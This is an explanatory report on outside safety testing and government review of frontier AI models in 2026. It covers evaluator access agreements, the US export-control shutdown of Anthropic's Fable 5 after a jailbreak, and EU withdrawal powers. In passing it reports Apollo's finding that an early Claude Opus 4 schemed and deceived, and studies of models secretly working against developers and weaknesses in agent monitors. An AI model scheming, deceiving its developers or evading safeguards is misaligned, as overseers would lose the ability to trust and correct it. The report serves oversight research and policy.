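Britain's government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The American equivalent, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. OpenAI promised in 2024 to let the American institute examine its next frontier model early, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

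The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) get models through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of what the company's models can do in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and attempts to break its products' safeguards.

The developer decides which version of a model to give testers. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model and later the versions it was considering for launch, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Testers need both because early access gives them time to find problems, and they can confirm that the developer fixed those problems only by testing the final version.

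Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous. They also point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means.

Testers usually report flaws to the developer, which can then fix them, and they can also inform their own government. Neither institute can order a developer to delay a release, so the company would still decide even if testers thought a model was too dangerous to release.

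### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that created a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities. According to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026), the order was prompted by concern that Anthropic's Mythos model could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments.

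The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has crossed it. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

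The 30-day review window is a maximum, so a developer that takes part could offer ten days and release on the eleventh. Developers can also decline to take part and offer no time at all. The government's first draft asked for up to 90 days, while companies pushed for 14. Under the final text, the scheme cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government cannot approve or block launches under the scheme.

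The developer can release the model on the planned date even if the agencies are still testing it. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify for the review. The order gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role, so CAISI has little formal part in the review.

Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also welcomed it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous systems. According to Mondaq's analysis, the administration hoped voluntary participation would achieve nearly the same result as mandatory approval. That could work if companies find it hard to refuse an administration that buys their products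 and could regulate them, as they did three months later with a different request.

### How Washington shut out the British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The request covered models that the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. A senior US official said the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

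Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before launching it on 1 September, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes that decision to the American request, but according to ITPro, the request came later in September. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote only that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

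The White House reversed its position in October. Developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters on 11 October in the Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and announced it the next day. When Bloomberg asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

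According to Kommersant, the companies did not object to the White House's request. The episode suggests that informal pressure from the White House can change what developers do before a launch, even without a licensing law. It also deprived the public of an independent check for several weeks.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The most direct known advice against releasing a frontier model came from Apollo Research, a private organisation that studies whether models deceive the people they work for. In 2025 Anthropic let Apollo test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version to customers or its own staff. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model.

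Anthropic had noticed similar behaviour in its own tests. It thought much of the problem came from the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions, and it trained the model further. It then judged that the final version behaved roughly like models already in use, and released it in May 2025.

Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about. But developers routinely replace early versions, and Anthropic's own results gave it a reason to keep training this one. Apollo's warning may have made that work more urgent or thorough, or Anthropic may have done the same work without it.

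Anthropic published Apollo's verdict on the early version but none on the final one. Customers therefore had to trust Anthropic's judgement that the fix had worked. A reviewer with the power to delay could have insisted on testing the fixed model before release. That would have delayed Anthropic somewhat and shown whether Apollo still objected.

### Fixes to products and to tests

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, led OpenAI to fix two security flaws after launch. In July 2025 CAISI got early access to learn how the system worked, and its staff later attacked the released version. The flaws they found were previously unknown and, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session.

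CAISI's staff at first thought that attackers could not use the flaws, and changed their minds only after further analysis. A tester with a few days before a launch might well have stopped at that first conclusion, which is a good argument for giving testers more time before release and for continuing to test afterward.

OpenAI also says its work with the two institutes strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse. It describes improvements to products but does not mention delaying a launch to make them.

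Outsiders had an earlier influence on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. It ran the experiments itself because few outside organisations had the equipment, and it invited outsiders, including METR, to criticise the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that their advice changed the final experiments. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

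This review came at the right time, before anyone could copy the weights, and it improved the evidence OpenAI used. The company still decided what the improved experiments meant. OpenAI claims that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but its examples describe better tests and more information, and none involves a refused or postponed launch.

### What the British tests did for GPT-6 Astra

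The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. De Zoete confirmed the tests in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's account of the letter does not show that the tests changed the launch.

British testers may have encouraged OpenAI to initially restrict Astra's most advanced cyber functions, but the company's own Critical rating gave it enough reason to do so. No public evidence connects the restriction to the testers' findings.

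The institute could make its influence easier to judge by publishing the date it gave OpenAI its results and a general list of the changes OpenAI made afterwards. It could publish both without describing any weakness an attacker could use.

### Verdicts that come too late

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

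METR had not shown that the model was dangerous, since an unsupported conclusion can still be true. But a reviewer who finds the case for safety inadequate has a good reason to ask for a better one before release. By May, Claude Opus 4.6 had been available for about three months, so METR's verdict came too late to affect the launch, though it could influence how Anthropic wrote its next report.

METR also tests some models before release. METR's *Updates* lists a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Customers could therefore read the findings at launch, but outsiders could not use them to argue for a delay, so any such argument had to take place in private.

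In 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with outside testers, which required them to get its written approval before publishing. The agreements treated the outputs of unreleased models and the agreements' own terms as confidential. OpenAI said it used its right of approval to check for confidential material and factual errors. It also said that it offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and that payment never depended on the results.

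These rules protect real secrets, and publishing every flaw before it is fixed could help attackers. But if a tester learns a week before launch that managers have discounted a warning, the rules also bar the tester from telling the public without the company's permission. Publishing may be easier after the model is released, but by then the public is already exposed to the danger.

### Evaluators with desks inside Anthropic

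An embedded evaluator could learn of such a warning much earlier. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same level of access at OpenAI, which also spoke of "editorial independence".

According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI were as of 5 October still negotiating for strict control over evaluators' publications. They feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it sought the removal of confidential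 information but not approval over the full text of reports.

Under an agreement reached by 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

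UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This may matter more than access to any document, because an employee who thinks managers have explained away a bad test can mention it to someone who does not report to those managers.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Like those inspectors, METR is in the building every day, but they work for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR can only report what it finds. Anthropic also chose METR and could later replace it.

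Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level study a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at that level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could stop it from publishing an unwelcome conclusion, even though the subject is one of the gravest. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

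### How much a redaction can hide

A separate METR project at Anthropic shows why the rules on redaction matter. From 12 August to 29 October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very unsure of that figure.

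Anthropic had the right to remove unpublished information from the report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, because a safety report that helps every company speed up could do more harm than good, but it would justify hiding much of the evidence whenever a warning concerns rapid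 progress.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its scaling policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Cotra could publish her opinion, but Anthropic would decide whether it had crossed the threshold.

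In early 2026, METR assessed four developers, which gave it their most capable internal models and information about how the companies used and monitored those models. The companies approved what METR could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure as a review of whole companies, to be repeated periodically whether or not a release is due. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argued that periodic reviews are much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release.

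METR is right about dangers inside the company, but a launch gives the reviewer a date by which the developer wants an answer. A company that receives a worrying periodic report can promise to study it and carry on. A good arrangement would use periodic reviews to find problems and give someone the authority to hold the next release until the company had dealt with them.

### OpenAI's four agreements

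On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are AI research laboratories, and Goodfire specialises in studying how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

The table compares them with METR's agreement at Anthropic. It combines the terms thezvi quotes with details from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report.

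| Agreement | Subject | Length | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date reported | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must know about substantive talks with others | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
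| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which it trains a model through rewards | Not reported | Not reported | Findings after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
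| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unwanted behaviour that appears during training | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Some findings as the work progresses |

Each project could find something important. Apollo's team of six will look for signs that training has rewarded models for undermining their developers, and will check whether models try to do so during internal use. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies. Transluce will examine the tests themselves, so it may find dangers that the test results don't show.

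The restrictions could still keep readers from learning that a warning was dismissed. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a bad result. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers would not learn what the employee said.

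As thezvi points out, none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's work in 2027 should come closest, because OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results affect release decisions. An evaluator with that information could trace a bad result from the test to the managers who approved the launch.

According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests some independence. But OpenAI's engineers are the main readers of Goodfire's research, which makes it closer to contract research than to outside review, however useful it may be.

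### Less than Altman promised

Critics agreed that the terms gave the groups less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. Under the terms in Apollo's announcement, OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones.

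OpenAI acknowledged that METR's project was narrower than METR had proposed. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not yet approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

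OpenAI's reply is reasonable for a trial, since a company needs practice to learn how to host evaluators, but it does not show that OpenAI has met Altman's promise. Anthropic gave METR considerably more access despite facing the same lack of standards and the same worry about secrets. OpenAI could answer the criticism by announcing when each evaluator will get broader access.

OpenAI had already tried a short version. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported that one employee from each had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI redacted some of the findings. The exercise shows that outsiders with inside access can find problems quickly, but it did not address whether to release a particular model.

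### Three dismissed researchers

OpenAI's staff may also hesitate to talk to outsiders because the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026. Korbak had been its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the design of its models. Its investigators found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to him. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not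 the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with the outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. Wang was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once.

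Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the evidence. OpenAI may have had good grounds to enforce its rules, and disappearing messages make it harder for a company to check what its staff shared. But OpenAI may also have treated ordinary contact with a safety researcher as a breach.

The effect on other employees is the same whichever account is true. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is easy to understand when the rules are unclear. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing what employees may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent evaluations, broad access and protection of auditors from retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль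 замість безпеки*.

Evaluators face a milder version of the same pressure. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But a company unhappy with a report can still invite a different evaluator next time.

### Audits required by law

A law can make outside review compulsory, so that a developer can no longer avoid criticism by not inviting reviewers. Illinois and California took up the issue in 2026. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers. California's AB 1405 deals with registering AI auditors, and its SB 813 with independent organisations that would verify AI companies' safety practices.

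A developer can meet an audit requirement by completing the audit, whatever the auditor concludes, unless the law also forbids release without a favourable report. Registering auditors can help the public identify qualified ones, but it doesn't determine whether a model is released. None of the three measures appears to require a favourable audit before release, so an adverse one would not by itself stop a launch.

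An audit could still make the launch riskier for the developer. Suppose an auditor at Halden, the hypothetical company whose model copied customers' passwords, writes that managers blamed the test software without checking it. Halden could release the model the next morning. But if customers' passwords then leaked, a state attorney general could use the audit to show that the managers had received a warning.

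## Which governments can order a model held back or withdrawn?

The United States and the European Union can both order a model held back or withdrawn, within limits. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline for about 18 days, although lawyers doubt that export law allows this. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had an explicit power to restrict or withdraw a model, which it does not appear to have used. Congress has not given any American agency a similar power.

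### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

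Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified US officials of the launch several times beforehand and that they had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

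After the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to a Politico report summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, Amazon was instead answering a request from the administration for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

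Officials spent much of the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m. the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had shut down both models for everyone.

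National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order did not formally ban the models in the United States, and a company that had already verified its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans. But it also barred the developer's foreign employees from using the models at work, which a veto over public release would not have done.

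### What the jailbreak showed

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, this jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

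Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but one outside expert agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that a system's defenders normally ask.

Administration officials described a much worse problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said it understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The five other companies may have shown officials different evidence, which would explain part of the disagreement.

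### Who judged the evidence

A White House official said the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Nairametrics' *Amazon CEO's complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that security researchers began testing the claims independently. President Trump then approved the order, although some in the White House worried that it would hinder innovation.

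In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged to CAISI, the department's testing institute. Other departments did not formally review the decision. Kessler explained that the bureau consults them when reviewing a licence application, but need not do so when it privately notifies a company that a particular export requires a licence.

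CAISI's view does not clearly support the order. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic, the company under review, has made that verdict public, and very strong safeguards could still be too weak for a model this capable. But if CAISI thought well of the original safeguards, someone else in government must have made the case for an emergency. Publishing CAISI's assessment, without any details useful to attackers, would help settle the matter.

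### What Anthropic heard before the shutdown

A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not explain. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said instead that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

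These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* describes Amodei asking for more time and information without promising to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Amodei may have been willing to fix a flaw but unwilling to withdraw the model before seeing why he should, and officials in a hurry may have taken that as a refusal.

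Lutnick's letter did not explain much either. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters account in which the feared users include Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Neither account describes the technical flaw that Anthropic was supposed to fix, and the licence requirement had no end date.

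Anthropic judged a warning from Amazon to be weak, while the government took it seriously. Anthropic's later tests support its judgement of this particular jailbreak. Officials did not have those results on 12 June, so a hold of a few days to get them would have been easy to defend. An open-ended order was harder to justify, especially for Mythos 5, because the jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards, which had little to do with a version that only trusted organisations could use.

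### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts believe that every current model is vulnerable to some jailbreak, in which case no current model could be approved under that standard.

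The government eventually accepted less. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

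On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he sent a letter lifting the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

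The order therefore worked as a power to delay, since Anthropic got its models back after making changes. But nobody had told the company at the start what to change, and it is unclear which changes mattered. The classifier dealt with the reported jailbreak, while the promises of access and cooperation gave the government influence over later models. Lutnick did not clarify this publicly, writing only that two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

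### Safety review or politics?

The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months. Sacks had accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a senior Pentagon official called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex".

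Some officials also had concerns unrelated to this quarrel. According to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic's side says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also describes a fear that China could copy the model by training another one on its answers.

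This history suggests that the jailbreak triggered the order, but that officials issued it mainly because they already feared what the underlying model could do and no longer trusted Anthropic to control access to it. That would also explain why they included Mythos 5. These are legitimate concerns for a safety review, but if they were the reason, the government should have said so and let Anthropic respond. Instead, Anthropic spent two weeks arguing about a jailbreak that other models could match.

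Retaliation is harder to prove or rule out. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Officials had also subjected an OpenAI model to reviews that OpenAI called unsustainable, so Anthropic was not their only target. But the government never published a test for whether a model has reached that level, so a company that officials dislike cannot tell whether they are treating it like its rivals.

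### Doubts about the legal basis

Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 mainly with goods, software and technical information in mind. When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the model stays on its servers and only the questions and answers travel. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that makes this point. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He said it might also conflict with constitutional protection of speech, since courts have treated published computer code as speech.

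Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. It argued that no statute authorised the order and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used that doctrine in February to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which may make it harder for a court to rule on them.

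Anthropic complied and negotiated, which was probably sensible for a company preparing to sell shares, since a lawsuit might have kept the models offline for longer. The government's power therefore rests partly on what a company risks by challenging it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing scheme that Trump had created ten days before the order. TechCentral reported a warning from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" against any inconvenient company.

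### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission, the EU's executive, a specific power to order AI models held back or withdrawn. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They do not need approval before release, so a model can go on sale unless the Commission steps in.

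Articles 91 to 93 set out what the Commission can do.

1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. Its AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
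3. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.
4. The Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

If a developer does not comply with the Commission's request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. A developer that expected to earn more than that from a model might accept the fine, although defying the Commission would put the rest of its European business at risk.

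The Act is less clear about how much evidence a withdrawal needs. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The dialogue is also optional. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore skip some steps in an emergency, though the EU's courts would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic measure.

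Developers have better procedural protection in the EU than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, unless the matter is too urgent. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. If the Commission had received Amazon's report, it could have asked Anthropic for the comparison with other models before deciding. It would also have needed much longer than a day, a delay that could be dangerous if a jailbreak did help attackers.

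The Commission could begin using these powers on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their duties. There appears to be no public case of the Commission restricting or withdrawing a model. It may have taken some of the earlier steps without announcing them, since the Act protects the confidentiality of what developers hand over.

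The Act generally does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, or a model that a company uses only for internal processes that do not affect other people's rights or its services to customers. The Commission would therefore struggle to stop a developer from using a dangerous model to build the next one.

National authorities in Europe can also act under other laws. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The order was about privacy and child protection rather than catastrophic risk.

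### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a review by a board committee.

The accord is voluntary and no agency or court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that fires its auditor or ignores the committee faces only embarrassment and whatever pressure the White House chooses to apply. After June that pressure is considerable, but a company cannot know in advance what will provoke it. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

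### Who would decide under the American proposals

By mid-2026 the heads of the leading AI companies broadly agreed that the US government should have some role in judging models, but they disagreed about who should make the final decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that in the plan OpenAI published in June, the evaluator cannot block a release. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system that would give the government that power.

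Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modelled his proposed standards body on Finra, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Most of the proposed body's board would be independent technical experts. Once its tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before release in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the idea. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that if compliance is voluntary, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

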